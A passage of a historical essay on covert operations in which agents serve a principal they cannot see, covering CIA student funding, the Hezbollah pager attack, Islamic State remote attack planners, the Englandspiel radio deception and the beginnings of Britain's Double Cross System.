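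The CIA therefore had to let new people into the secret repeatedly. It chose certain officers and had them sign a secrecy oath before telling them what the secret was. They were then "witting" and could face prosecution if they talked. Ordinary members and most of the staff thought the money came from the foundations.

This deception was easier to maintain than Crypto's in one respect. The students mostly did work they believed in and would have wanted to do anyway, so they had no rigged product to discover. The weak point was the funding. In 1964 a congressional inquiry into tax-exempt foundations named several that passed on CIA money. The association then hired Michael Wood as a fundraiser, and he couldn't understand why he had so little say over its international work. In 1966 the association's president, Philip Sherburne, who wanted to end its dependence on the CIA, told Wood that the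 CIA was the reason.

Like Frutiger and Caflisch, Wood came across something that made no sense through his job. He had not signed a secrecy oath, and he took the story to the magazine Ramparts. In February 1967, shortly before the article appeared, the association admitted the funding. President Lyndon Johnson's government then ended covert CIA support for American educational and voluntary organisations.

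### The companies behind the pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Crypto Museum attributed the operation to Israeli intelligence within days, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving it.

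The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said BAC Consulting, a small firm in Budapest, had made them under licence. The head of BAC told NBC News that she was only an intermediary, and the Hungarian government said the firm had no factory in the country. The New York Times reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies helped hide who was making the pagers.

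The Washington Post reported that a former Gold Apollo sales representative, whom Hezbollah already trusted, recommended the pager model to the group. She praised its large battery, where the Israelis had hidden the explosive. Officials told the newspaper that she knew nothing about this, and former Israeli agents later said the same on American television. That may well be true, since a saleswoman is more convincing when she believes what she is saying. But if she had known, the officials would have had a strong reason to deny it, to protect her from revenge.

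The pager operation depended entirely on a sealed battery that a salesperson would never open, so the companies didn't need to last for decades or have a research department.

### What a working business adds

Crypto paid its staff ordinary wages for tasks that already had an ordinary explanation, whereas a handler on Telegram has to persuade each recruit to do something odd and usually has to pay extra for it. Bühler flew to Tehran because salesmen visit their customers, and the engineers built what their managers asked for. Their colleagues treated this work as normal, so a new employee would have had little reason to ask who was really in charge.

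But Crypto could only stay in business if its staff were competent, and this made the secret hard to protect. Governments wouldn't keep buying machines that broke down. When Crypto's inexperienced engineers built its first electronic model, the Italian army sent back all 82 machines it had received. Crypto needed better engineers, but they were more likely to see what was wrong with the algorithms. The secret was in the product they worked on. A service can avoid this problem by hiding its secret in something the staff never examine, such as a battery or a foundation's accounts.

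Employees who noticed that something was wrong rarely exposed it. Spörndli stayed for 16 years, although he thought the algorithms "always looked fishy". He sometimes told himself that it might be better if the Americans knew what dictators were saying to each other, which he later called a "cheap self-excuse". Caflisch stayed until 1995. She said that employees with suspicions had to leave or accept the situation, and after the 2020 revelations she wondered whether she should have left earlier.

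## Directing attackers from a distance through encrypted apps

The people who took instructions from Islamic State by phone in the mid-2010s knew they were serving the jihadist group, which held much of Syria and Iraq from 2014, and they wanted its attacks to succeed. But most had never met the person writing to them, and some didn't know who it was. Crypto's engineers were in almost the opposite position, having worked beside their managers for years without learning whom they really served.

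Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, used the term "virtual planner" for an ISIL member who finds supporters abroad over the internet and helps them carry out attacks where they live. Earlier propagandists could publish sermons and hope that somebody acted on them, but a planner could answer one supporter's doubts all day. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman thought this constant contact could recreate the social pressure of a local cell without exposing ISIL's own members to arrest.

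Other researchers chose names that reflect how much control they thought the planners had. Bridget Moreng called them "virtual puppeteers" in 2016. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) preferred "entrepreneurs" because the same men also gave travel advice and made introductions. The political scientist John Mueller called them "cybercoaches" and doubted that their coaching was of much use.

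It is also unclear how far the planners were acting for a principal. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe them as part of a hierarchical division for attacks abroad, which assigned them to regions by nationality and language. Meleagrou-Hitchens, in Rappler's *Study* (2017), thought the group's leaders left them "largely to their own devices". If he is right, a recruit who believed he was obeying Islamic State may have been carrying out a planner's own idea. The group could still claim the attack afterwards.

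### Junaid Hussain's summer

Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, went to Syria in 2013 while on bail and became the best-known English-speaking planner. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) links him to nine cases between May and August 2015, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Malaysia. In one, a supporter in Malaysia stole the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government personnel. This plot succeeded, perhaps because the recruit could do all of it online.

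The other eight were plots to kill people, and the attackers reached their target in only one. In May 2015 two men opened fire outside an event in Garland, Texas. They wounded a security guard before a police officer shot them dead. Hussain later boasted that he had directed the attack, but Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found no clear evidence that he had planned it. One of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas on the day of the attack, and the FBI couldn't read them.

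Hussain's part in the case of Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, is much clearer. Abdulkader wanted to travel to Syria, but Hussain helped persuade him to attack at home instead, chose a victim and laid out a plan. Abdulkader's accomplice, whom Hussain also accepted as genuine, was an FBI informant. Agents arrested Abdulkader after he bought a rifle in a sting, and he got 20 years in prison.

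In North Carolina, by contrast, the teenager Justin Sullivan seems to have decided nearly everything himself. He told Hussain that he would soon carry out an attack, and said no when Hussain asked whether he could make a video first. His father had already called the police about him, and an undercover FBI employee had gained his confidence online. He is serving a life sentence.

Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones use Sullivan's chats to show that Hussain could be both a handler and a friend to his recruits. Mueller read the same exchange and thought the request for a video might be about the only coaching Sullivan got. Mueller seems to be right about the planning. But Sullivan spent most of his time alone in his room, and getting replies from a well-known fighter may have mattered to him apart from any instructions.

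Some people refused to carry out attacks. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, who lived in Minnesota, turned down a request from Hussain and a colleague, and a court later convicted him of lying about the contact. Many others probably refused too, or stopped replying. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report that Indian intelligence officials believed one planner had been in touch with over 800 Indians.

### The fighter who did not exist

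Rachid Kassim, a former social worker from Roanne in central France, played the same role for French speakers as Hussain did for English speakers. His best-known case is the attempt by two women to blow up a car near Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in September 2016. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman used it to show how quickly a planner could build a network. In their account, none of the women involved had any relationship with one another until Kassim brought them together.

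*La tentative d'attentat aux bonbonnes de gaz à Paris* (2019), by the French research centre Centre d'analyse du terrorisme, gives a different account. In this version, the two women, Ines Madani and Ornella Gilligmann, met on social media about three months before the attempt. Madani, who was 19, was posing as "Abou Junayd", a male fighter back from Syria who wanted to attack France. Gilligmann, a mother of three, fell in love with him. When the women met in person, Madani introduced herself as his sister. Throughout the preparations, Gilligmann didn't realise that Madani was "Abou Junayd".

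Kassim advised Gilligmann and Madani, and each sent him a video before the attack claiming responsibility for it. But Gilligmann proposed the method, though Kassim had been suggesting something similar to his followers, and the two women chose the place while driving around Paris that night. The car failed to catch fire. Kassim played the role described in the earlier account only after this failure, when he found Madani a hiding place with another supporter, Amel Sakaou, and sent them Sarah Hervouet, who had told him she couldn't act alone. Police arrested the three within days, after Hervouet stabbed an officer.

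Madani deceived Gilligmann from the same city, while the planner in Syria made no secret of who he was. Gilligmann knew which cause she was serving. A false flag normally hides the principal, but Madani lied only about herself, and the lie worked because an impressive fighter was more persuasive than a teenager who had failed to get to Syria. The prosecutor accepted that Madani had drawn Gilligmann in this way, but told the court that "love doesn't excuse everything", according to Crux's *France seeks prison for 2 women in failed Notre Dame plot* (2019). Madani got 30 years and Gilligmann 25, according to Euronews (2019). Kassim, who had probably died in Iraq two years earlier, got life in his absence, according to The National's *Notre Dame bomb plot*.

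Kassim did have deadlier recruits. French authorities believe he was in contact with the man who murdered a police captain and his partner in Magnanville in June 2016. The following month, two 19-year-olds killed Jacques Hamel, an elderly priest, in his church in Normandy, and police shot them dead. The two attackers lived more than 400 miles apart and met in person only shortly before the attack. Investigators think Kassim introduced them, which may have been his most important contribution.

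Kassim wasn't the only influence on the priest's killers. In 2022 a French court convicted him of complicity in the killing and three other men of a separate offence, associating with terrorist criminals. VOA reported that one of the three was a cousin of one killer and had kept strengthening his resolve. Another had visited the second killer two days before the attack and knew what he intended. Kassim's recruits also had overlapping social circles. Hervouet had at different times thought of marrying the Magnanville killer and one of the priest's killers.

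### Two attacks in Bavaria

In July 2016, two asylum seekers carried out attacks in Bavaria within a week of each other, both while exchanging messages with someone abroad. The Süddeutsche Zeitung published extracts from both chats, and Worldcrunch translated them into English.

The first attacker was a 17-year-old who wounded several people on a train near Würzburg before police shot him dead. His contact had suggested a different kind of attack that would do more damage, but the boy didn't have the skill for it and wouldn't wait to learn, because he wanted to die that night. He had chosen the method and the date himself, so the contact only encouraged him and arranged for his video to reach Islamic State.

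The contact had more influence on the attack in Ansbach six days later. The attacker, a 27-year-old Syrian whose asylum claim had failed, had twice tried to kill himself. On the evening of the attack he hesitated because of the security at a music festival, and wrote that his contact had no idea what he was going through. The contact told him to go to a nearby restaurant instead, and he did. His bomb killed him and injured 15 people.

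Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think the bomber might have given up if nobody had been writing to him, and the messages support this. They also write that he set the bomb off as his handler had advised. But according to DW's *Saudi Arabia 'to help in German probes'* (2016), investigators concluded that the bomb exploded too early, and that the plan had been for him to leave it in a crowd and film the result. If so, the handler got him to go ahead but could not make sure the plan worked.

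Nobody has publicly established who these contacts were. Bavaria's interior minister said that the Ansbach contact had "a significant influence" on the attack, but that it was unclear whether he belonged to Islamic State, according to DW's *Ansbach attacker may have had accomplice* (2016). Der Spiegel traced both chats to possible supporters in Saudi Arabia, not to Syria. In a third German case, a 15-year-old girl stabbed a policeman in Hannover in February 2016 after taking advice from someone called "Leyla". She carried out only part of what "Leyla" had asked for. Months later, investigators still did not know who "Leyla" was.

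### Nobody could check who was writing

A recruit usually couldn't confirm that the person messaging him was a fighter in Syria, and the planner couldn't meet the recruit or ask people who knew him. An undercover officer could therefore pose as either one. Unlike a real planner, the officer could also meet the recruit in person.

Mueller found FBI informants or undercover agents in five of the seven American plots he reviewed. In one case, Emanuel Lutchman was planning a New Year's Eve attack in Rochester, New York, and his planner in Syria, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, did not notice that all three of Lutchman's accomplices were working for the FBI.

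Al-Sudani did even worse with Mohamed Jalloh, a former National Guard soldier. He sent Jalloh $700 and then put him in touch with a trusted contact in the United States so that they could plan an attack together. The contact was an FBI informant, and Jalloh was sentenced to 11 years in prison. A handler in a traditional network would choose a cutout he had met and tested, but al-Sudani had to rely on someone he knew only through messages.

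Suspicion didn't help much either. In the flat outside Paris, Madani and Sakaou decided that Hervouet was probably working for French intelligence, but she was a genuine recruit. Kassim had sent her, yet he was no better able to prove it than they were.

Fame could make planners easier to trust. Supporters sought Hussain out because they had heard of him, and some asked him to approve attacks they had already planned. But the police also knew of him, and contact with him helped draw their attention to a group in New England. By mid-2016, four of the most influential English-speaking planners were dead, including Hussain, and a fifth was in custody. "Leyla" avoided that risk by staying anonymous, though police officers can imitate an anonymous planner much more easily.

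Family ties are another way to be sure of someone. In 2017 two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, plotted to bomb an airliner under the direction of two men in Syria. One of those men was also their brother, so they knew who was writing to them. *Operation Silves* singles the plot out because the organisers supplied material as well as advice. But Lebanese officials said the family tie had also led them to listen to the brothers' phones since 2016, because one brother was a commander in Syria. The plotters gave up on the airliner, and the two in Sydney were working on something else when police arrested them.

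### How often it worked

Even the number of such plots is disputed. Zammit, in *Islamic State’s Virtually Planned Terror Plots* (2018), gathered the published estimates and added his own for Australia:

| Where and when | Plots with a virtual planner | All plots linked to Islamic State | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2014 to February 2017 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| Europe, 2014 to October 2016 | 16 | 38 | 42% |
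| Australia, 2014 to 2017 | 5 | 19 | 26% |

The European figure leaves out three plots in which the attackers received instructions online but had also fought abroad. The share is half if they are included. Zammit originally counted six plots in Australia. He removed one after the sentencing, when it emerged that both of the attacker's overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

These figures add up to 29, but Kim Cragin and Ari Weil counted only 17 virtually planned plots in the whole of the West up to the end of 2017. Researchers evidently disagree about how much a contact has to do before a plot counts as virtually planned.

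Mueller's review appeared in 2017. In the seven American cases, the only deaths were among the attackers. In Europe he found about 13 plots with signs of online instruction, and thought the killing of the priest was the only fatal attack in which coaching had clearly played a large part. Most of the people jihadists killed in Europe between 2014 and 2016 died in three attacks. Islamic State had trained and sent the men who carried out two of them, and there was no sign of contact with terrorists overseas in the third, in Nice.

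He blamed the recruits, whom he considered mostly naive, indiscreet or troubled, and the planners' inability to see this from Syria. One group of planners spent 17 months trying to get a small band of sympathisers in India to carry out an attack, but supplied only two rusty pistols and 20 unusable bullets. The police had been tapping the phones and arrested all the sympathisers.

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues replied in 2019 that it was wrong to treat early failures as the final result. They argued that armed groups usually do badly with a new technology, learn from their mistakes, improve, and then face countermeasures. In their view, Hussain was careless about security but showed how fast a planner could mobilise people he had never met. They saw the Bavarian attacks as the breakthrough, because more secure messaging left the police with no warning.

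They are right that encryption made some attackers harder to detect. But if early failures were part of learning, later attacks should have succeeded, and two attacks that killed only the attackers are weak evidence of a breakthrough. Kassim's record is mixed too. According to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, he was thought to be behind more than half of the 17 plots that France foiled in 2016, which means at least nine failures, compared with two attacks that killed three people. By 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues themselves noted that such plots seemed to have become rarer.

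The method may have worked better in Southeast Asia. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), by Cragin and Weil, concludes that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by returning fighters, but treats Southeast Asia as a possible warning. Indonesian authorities blamed the planner Bahrun Naim for an attack in Jakarta in January 2016 that killed four civilians. Naim often sent money as well as advice. But only two of the eight plots that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues connect with him ended in an attack.

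All these failure rates are uncertain and probably too high. Researchers know most about plots in which the police had an informant or seized a phone, and most of those plots failed. If an attacker dies and nobody can read his messages, a directed attack can look like the work of one man. Investigators at first mistook two of the attacks linked to Kassim for lone-actor attacks. On the other hand, Islamic State gained prestige by claiming attacks it had little to do with. Correcting for both problems might raise the success rate somewhat, but it seems unlikely to make remote direction as deadly as sending trained men.

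### After the caliphate

Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019, but its branches still direct attackers remotely. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) describes how the branch based in Afghanistan guides attackers through messaging platforms. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens had expected planners to lose credibility once they could no longer write from land the group controlled. Zammit doubted this because people in Somalia, Libya and even Britain had already encouraged or directed attackers online.

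An attacker may not need a planner. On 1 January 2025 Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, more than all the American plots in Mueller's review combined. In testimony that March, Zelin (2025) classed the attack as inspired by Islamic State. Jabbar had done his own research on an earlier attack in Berlin.

Like the saboteurs whom Russia recruits on Telegram, Islamic State's recruits cost their organisers very little. They believed in the cause, so nobody had to pay them or hide the purpose of the attack, but they didn't always obey. The Würzburg attacker rejected his contact's advice because he was in a hurry to reach paradise, and Sullivan refused to make the video.

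## The Englandspiel: how London supplied a network the Germans controlled

In the Englandspiel, or "England game", German counter-intelligence in the occupied Netherlands deceived a British headquarters for almost two years. From March 1942, the Germans sent London messages over captured agents' radios, a technique called playback, and London responded by parachuting in more agents, weapons and money. The headquarters' mistake resembled that of the Islamic State planner al-Sudani, who could not tell from messages that his trusted contact in the United States was an FBI informant.

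The headquarters belonged to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain set up in July 1940 to stir up resistance in occupied Europe. Hermann Giskes ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. The country had a civilian occupation government, so the Abwehr couldn't arrest or question civilians there, and Giskes needed Joseph Schreieder of the SD, the SS intelligence service. Giskes wrote the messages and chose the drop zones, and Schreieder collected, questioned and guarded the agents, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*.

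### An informer and a radio operator

Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, and Huub Lauwers, his radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941. SOE had given them obviously forged identity cards, coins that were no longer valid and identical clothes. Their radio didn't work until a student found a faulty switch two months later.

Taconis was supposed to recruit and arm sabotage groups. He confided in a reserve captain in the resistance, who told a friend, George Ridderhof. Ridderhof was an Abwehr informer. Giskes didn't believe his first report and wrote on it that Ridderhof could go to the North Pole with his story, which gave the operation its German code name, Nordpol. But Ridderhof kept producing useful reports. He won the captain's trust by passing on information that Giskes could spare, and offered a lorry to collect the first weapons London dropped.

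The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942, with three coded messages on him, and Taconis three days later. They already understood the British codes, partly because an operator they had arrested the previous August had kept old messages in both coded and plain form. He worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which ran its own agents in the Netherlands. SOE had told its agents that if caught, they could give up their code and transmit for the enemy, as long as they left out their security check. Lauwers agreed to transmit after Giskes promised that Taconis wouldn't be executed.

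The first transmission took place at 2 p.m. on 15 March, according to Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoir. The Germans were ready to jam the signal if Lauwers strayed from the text. London replied, and on the night of 27 March the agent Nol Baatsen parachuted in near Steenwijk, where Ridderhof met him with the correct password. Two Dutch policemen who worked for Schreieder then arrested Baatsen.

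In their memoirs, Giskes remembered a thin crescent moon that night, while Schreieder remembered one so bright that he could sometimes drive without headlights. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note that compares the two books with captured German papers, found many such contradictions. It concluded that Giskes had evidently lied about one case to protect a prisoner who had cooperated. Details that depend on either man's memory are therefore unreliable.

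### A mistake made on purpose

A security check is a mark that an agent and headquarters agree on in advance, so that its absence warns headquarters that the agent is under enemy control. Lauwers reportedly had to get every 16th letter wrong. In this invented message, the 16th letter is the O of "stop" and the 32nd is the A of "valves":

| Who writes it | Text before encoding | Letters 16 and 32 |
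|---|---|---|
| A free agent | ARRIVED SAFELY STIP NEED MORE RADIO VELVES | Both wrong: the check is there |
| A prisoner who leaves out the check | ARRIVED SAFELY STOP NEED MORE RADIO VALVES | Both right: the check is missing |

The agent then encodes the text, so an eavesdropper hears only jumbled letters. Even someone who breaks the code sees a couple of spelling mistakes, which tired operators also make by accident.

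The Germans knew that agents used checks, so Lauwers gave them a false one, saying that he wrote "step" or "stip" instead of "stop". This could look right to someone who had read his old messages, because a "stop" that falls in the right place gives the same mistake under the real rule and the false one. As a prisoner he could then send FIELD READY STEP SEND AGENT AND STORES. The mistake in the 13th letter would satisfy the guard, but the 16th and 32nd letters are correct, so anyone in London who counted would know that the Germans had him.

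A check only shows that an agent was free when he encoded the message. According to TracesOfWar, the first three messages Lauwers sent from captivity were the ones he had been carrying when he was arrested, so they contained the real check. He sent the first message without it on 19 March. (In Time's version, the check was missing from the start.)

### Why London passed over the missing check

MI6 received SOE's radio traffic until July 1942. Its staff noticed that Lauwers's security check was missing and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of the Dutch section, attributed the omission to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference.

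Interference is a poor explanation because it adds mistakes. It might make a prisoner's message appear to contain the check, but it would rarely correct a deliberately wrong letter. Forgetfulness could explain one message, but Lauwers had included the check correctly in all 17 messages he sent as a free man, and he then used the false one for about seven months.

SOE's staff examined each missing security check separately and never the whole series. They thought checks were unreliable and mostly judged messages by their content. As van Rietschoten (2011) explains in *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel*, an analysis based on the Dutch official history, they thought the information from Lauwers couldn't have come from the Germans. They also believed the first weapons drop had succeeded. Both beliefs relied on what Giskes had let them hear.

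MI6 took its own agents' security checks seriously. When its operator Willem van der Reyden left out his check while transmitting under German control, MI6 broke off contact. TracesOfWar reports that it did the same when the Germans tried out the radio of another agent, Peter Niermeyer, that October. The checks could therefore work if London was willing to lose a radio link.

SOE made things worse after the Germans captured a second operator, Han Jordaan, in May. The Germans told London that Jordaan had found a new operator, and sent a message without Jordaan's security check. London replied that Jordaan should teach the new man to use it. The Germans now knew that something was missing, and Jordaan more or less had to tell them what it was.

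Lauwers later said he had also tried to spell out "caught" in the procedural signals, and had hidden "worked with Jerry" among the meaningless letters that padded each message. The operators in England only wrote down what they heard. Other people decoded the messages and left the padding out of the copies they passed on. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so nobody can confirm his account.

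When SOE postponed the first agent and then dropped rather poor supplies, Lauwers wrongly concluded that it had understood his warning and was deceiving the Germans in return. This was one reason he kept transmitting. SOE's permission to work for the enemy was safe only if London noticed the missing security check, and Lauwers could not find out whether it had.

### From one radio to eighteen

In twelve days, an order from London led the Germans to six agents they hadn't known about. The order, sent on 27 April 1942, told Taconis, who had been in prison for seven weeks, to contact someone called "Pijl" through a cigar shop in Haarlem. Schreieder sent a policeman instead. This led to two agents, one of whom revealed that he was due to meet others in Utrecht on 1 May. The police caught two more there, then used a phone number from one man's diary to find Jordaan, who gave away the sixth.

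Keeping cells apart does not protect them if the organiser gives one cell another's address. The agents were also partly to blame, because so many of them had arranged to meet in one place.

Schreieder treated his prisoners politely and told each of them that someone in London had betrayed him. As proof he described their training, down to the colour of a classroom wall. He had learned these details from earlier prisoners, but a new prisoner didn't know that. He often saw no point in keeping quiet, and his answers helped Schreieder convince the next man.

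From May 1942 London arranged for reception committees to meet its agents, because pilots had trouble finding the drop zones. The Germans provided the committees. They gained a radio with nearly every operator who landed. On one occasion London also dropped a radio for a local recruit who didn't exist. Van Rietschoten counts 18 captured radio lines, but they weren't all in use at once. Giskes had 11 in November 1943.

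SOE thought it was building a secret army of 1,070 saboteurs to support an Allied invasion. George Jambroes, who was to lead it, landed in June 1942 carrying the uncoded plan. In May 1943 an SOE memo described the sabotage organisation as complete, with 62 cells and some 420 men (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998, *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*), but no such organisation existed.

Giskes also staged events that London could hear about from other sources. When SOE ordered an attack on a radio station the German navy used to communicate with its submarines, German troops fired blanks for a few minutes and the newspapers reported a failed raid. Blizard announced a decoration for Taconis. Later the Germans blew up an old barge full of scrap aircraft parts in Rotterdam, and let a few British airmen escape to Spain. Some operations were harder to fake. When London wanted canal locks destroyed, Giskes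 stopped using the radio that had received the order and let SOE assume the agents had been arrested or were in hiding.

In August 1943 the Germans sent Sergeant Knoppers to England. He thought he was going to get instructions from the Dutch government in exile, and he carried reports that Giskes and Schreieder had written. He had little to tell London, but Seymour Bingham, who had replaced Blizard, took his arrival as a sign that all was well. Questioning Knoppers couldn't have exposed the deception, because he didn't know about it.

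### Other warnings

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding errors. Agents elsewhere made them constantly, because they worked in a hurry and in fear of arrest. So Marks sent the Netherlands a message that only a trained codebreaker could read. A genuine agent would have asked for a repeat, but no request came. *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* (Malcher, 2021) quotes Marks as saying there was "no other conceivable explanation" than capture. That is a bit too strong, since an agent in danger might have stayed off the air.

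A second test gave stronger evidence of German control. German operators habitually signed off with "HH", for "Heil Hitler". Marks had a message to the Netherlands end the same way, and the operator there immediately replied "HH". In January 1943 he reported his suspicions to his superiors, who took no action for months.

SOE also kept asking for people to come back and report in person, and something always happened to them:

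| Whom London asked for | What London heard | Where he was |
|---|---|---|
| Jambroes, leader of the secret army | Killed in a gunfight, November 1942 | In prison since June 1942 |
| Karel Beukema, his successor | Died in France, June 1943 | In prison since September 1942 |
| "Fred", a heroic saboteur | Arrested in Paris | Working for Schreieder as an informer |
| Jan Kist, sent to prepare an escape route | Arrested in Paris | In prison since February 1943 |

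Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, the Dutch officer who worked with SOE on the secret army, stopped providing agents for it at the end of May 1943, partly because none had returned.

The air force had its own evidence, because aircraft usually reached the drop zones without trouble and came under fire on the way home, after delivering their cargo. Britain lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on these flights. TracesOfWar gives the loss rate as more than 10%, compared with a normal rate of 1 to 3%. Heavy losses alone couldn't show who was receiving the drops, but the air force eventually suspended the flights.

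### The men who came back

Pieter Dourlein, whom the Germans arrested as he landed in March 1943, tapped out a warning in Morse on the heating pipes of his prison at Haaren. A prisoner on the floor below passed it on. A version reached de Bruijne in June, but it was so unclear that he thought the Germans had caught only some of the agents.

On the night of 29 August, Dourlein and another agent, Ben Ubbink, climbed out of a bathroom window on a rope made from their bedding. Giskes promptly told London, over a captured radio, that the Gestapo had arrested and turned the two men, who were now on their way to England as German spies. In November they reached Switzerland and told the Dutch military attaché that the whole organisation was in German hands. De Bruijne believed them, but his British colleague didn't. When they arrived in London in February 1944, SOE treated them as suspected traitors.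 They spent about three weeks in Brixton prison, until after the Normandy landings.

SOE had some reason to be careful. A real double agent might well arrive with a story about escaping, and the British were themselves playing back captured German agents by then. Ubbink also contradicted himself on some details. But Giskes's denunciation shouldn't have counted against the two men, because it came from the network they said the Germans controlled, and if they were right, the Germans had good reason to send it. The head of a Dutch resistance group also confirmed that the men had escaped, but SOE assumed that the Germans had staged the escape.

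Three more prisoners escaped in November, and Giskes told his superiors that the operation was practically finished. In April 1944 he sent SOE a sarcastic, unencrypted farewell, thanking it for its "long and successful co-operation". Giskes wrote in his book that the message went out over four radios on 1 April, but according to the CIA note, he spent four days sending it over two radios and part of it over a third before London stopped answering.

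### Counting the dead

By the usual count, the Germans captured 54 agents and 50 of them died. Giskes had obtained a promise from SS headquarters that they would live, but the SS killed most of them at Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

| Source | Agents counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Usual count | 54 captured | 50 |
| Time, from Giskes's memoir | 54 met on landing | 47 executed |
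| Lashmar and Staerck, from SOE files | 56 sent by October 1943, 43 of them met on landing | 48 (8 survived) |

The figures are closer than they look because they count different groups. Lashmar and Staerck count everyone SOE sent, including men who were never caught, but their figure of 43 excludes men the Germans arrested later, such as Lauwers. The 54 agents Time reports can't all have been met on landing. Van Rietschoten compares longer lists, of 61 and 73 names, which also include MI6 agents and people only loosely connected to the affair.

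About 86% of the agents in the SOE files died. Hooiveld (2025), in *Special Forces in een tuinstad*, found that the Dutch bureau that took over this work in 1944 sent 62 agents and lost 18, or 29%. Allied armies were advancing towards the later agents, so the Englandspiel can't explain the whole difference.

The Germans also used what they learned against the resistance. The Dutch official historian, Loe de Jong, put the total at 130 dead and over 200 imprisoned.

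### Treachery, sacrifice or incompetence

*Counter-Espionage*, The Spectator's 1953 review of Giskes's memoir, interpreted the story as pointing to treachery or "nearly inconceivable" incompetence. Giskes had six policemen operating 14 radio links, and trained operators can recognise each other's touch on the key as people recognise a voice. But SOE only began recording its agents' touch in 1943, and a skilled operator could imitate it.

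Suspicion fell mainly on Bingham. Ubbink thought nobody was in a better position to help the Germans. But Bingham joined the Dutch section after the Englandspiel had begun.

Others believed the British had discovered that the Germans controlled the network and sacrificed the agents as part of a deception. Lauwers thought so for the rest of his life. *Dossier Nordpol* (Wolters, 2003), a Dutch doctoral thesis, found strong indications that the sacrifice was deliberate, and the research site Englandspiel.eu still suggests that the British began the "game" themselves once they learned of the arrests.

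It is hard to see what London would have gained by sacrificing its agents. The Allies had not yet chosen an invasion site in 1942, which weakens the usual suggestion that London wanted the Germans to expect a landing in the wrong place. There is no sign that Germany kept more troops in the Netherlands because of the Englandspiel, and London would have been sacrificing aircraft and crews too. The burned telegrams look suspicious, but MI6 also burned SOE's telegrams from other countries. The lawyer Pieter Hans Hoets, one of the best-known supporters of the sacrifice theory, gave it up after talking to the British historian M.R.D. Foot.

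Foot blamed good German police work and incompetence in London. De Jong and the postwar Dutch parliamentary inquiry also concluded that the British had blundered. SOE's own review found that people had raised serious doubts by July 1942 and that nobody had tested them. SOE had another reason to avoid looking too closely, because its rival MI6 wanted to absorb it and did try to use the disaster to do so. Van Der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call the failure "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity, and points out that other SOE sections missed captured radios too. This explanation is the most convincing because the Germans kept up similar games for six months in Belgium and ten in France, which a traitor in the Dutch section wouldn't account for.

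### Many radios, one source

The Dutch game probably lasted longest because the Netherlands was cut off. Small aircraft could land in France at night and boats sailed regularly to Norway, but neither was possible in the Netherlands, so SOE learned about its agents there almost entirely by radio.

A principal can't tell a free network from a captured one by its messages if the captor writes what free agents would write. If an officer in London thinks there is a 10% chance that the Germans control the network, messages that are equally likely either way should leave his estimate at 10%, however many arrive. SOE's officers instead became more confident with each report of success. They also seem to have treated radios that agreed with each other as independent sources, although Giskes was writing the messages for all of them.

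A second channel can't verify an agent if the principal lets messages on the first channel determine what the second one broadcasts. When Dutch politicians wanted proof that Schreieder's informer Anton van der Waals really came from London, the Germans used a captured radio to ask for a particular announcement on Radio Oranje, the exiled government's station. London broadcast it, and the politicians gave van der Waals their colleagues' names. More than 150 arrests followed.

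London needed evidence that Giskes couldn't produce, such as a correct security check from an agent who had kept it secret, or a visit from Jambroes. Bingham finally tried to get some in September 1943 by dropping an agent over northern France without telling the network. The agent spent a few weeks in the Netherlands but couldn't get a clear picture. Ten days after that drop, SOE sent two more agents with orders to report to George van Vliet, a helper in Brussels whom it trusted but who was actually Ridderhof.

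## The Double Cross System: how Germany's spies in Britain came under British control

While Giskes was answering SOE over captured radios, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was using captured German spies to answer the Abwehr. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee supervising this work, wrote a secret report on it in the summer of 1945 and got permission to publish it about 25 years later. In the published report, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), he claimed that for most of the war MI5 "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain.

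### From capture to the first message

The system began with a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom MI5 called Snow. He had worked for MI6 and then for the Germans, and it was never quite clear which side he preferred. The police arrested him when war broke out in September 1939, and MI5 had him call Hamburg on his German radio from a cell in Wandsworth Prison. The Germans put him in touch with a photographer who worked for them and sent him money through a woman near Bournemouth, which led MI5 to both. Snow also sent the Germans the details they used to forge identity papers for spies they sent later, so MI5 knew what to look for.

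In the autumn of 1940 more than 25 spies landed by parachute or small boat, ahead of an expected German invasion. They were badly trained, and hardly any could have got a radio working without help from British technicians. MI5 could use a captured spy only if he had not yet contacted Germany when he was caught, almost nobody had seen the arrest, he agreed to cooperate, and MI5 understood his code. Few cases met all these conditions. A spy called Jacobs broke his ankle on landing, and too many people heard about it. He was also defiant, and Britain executed him.

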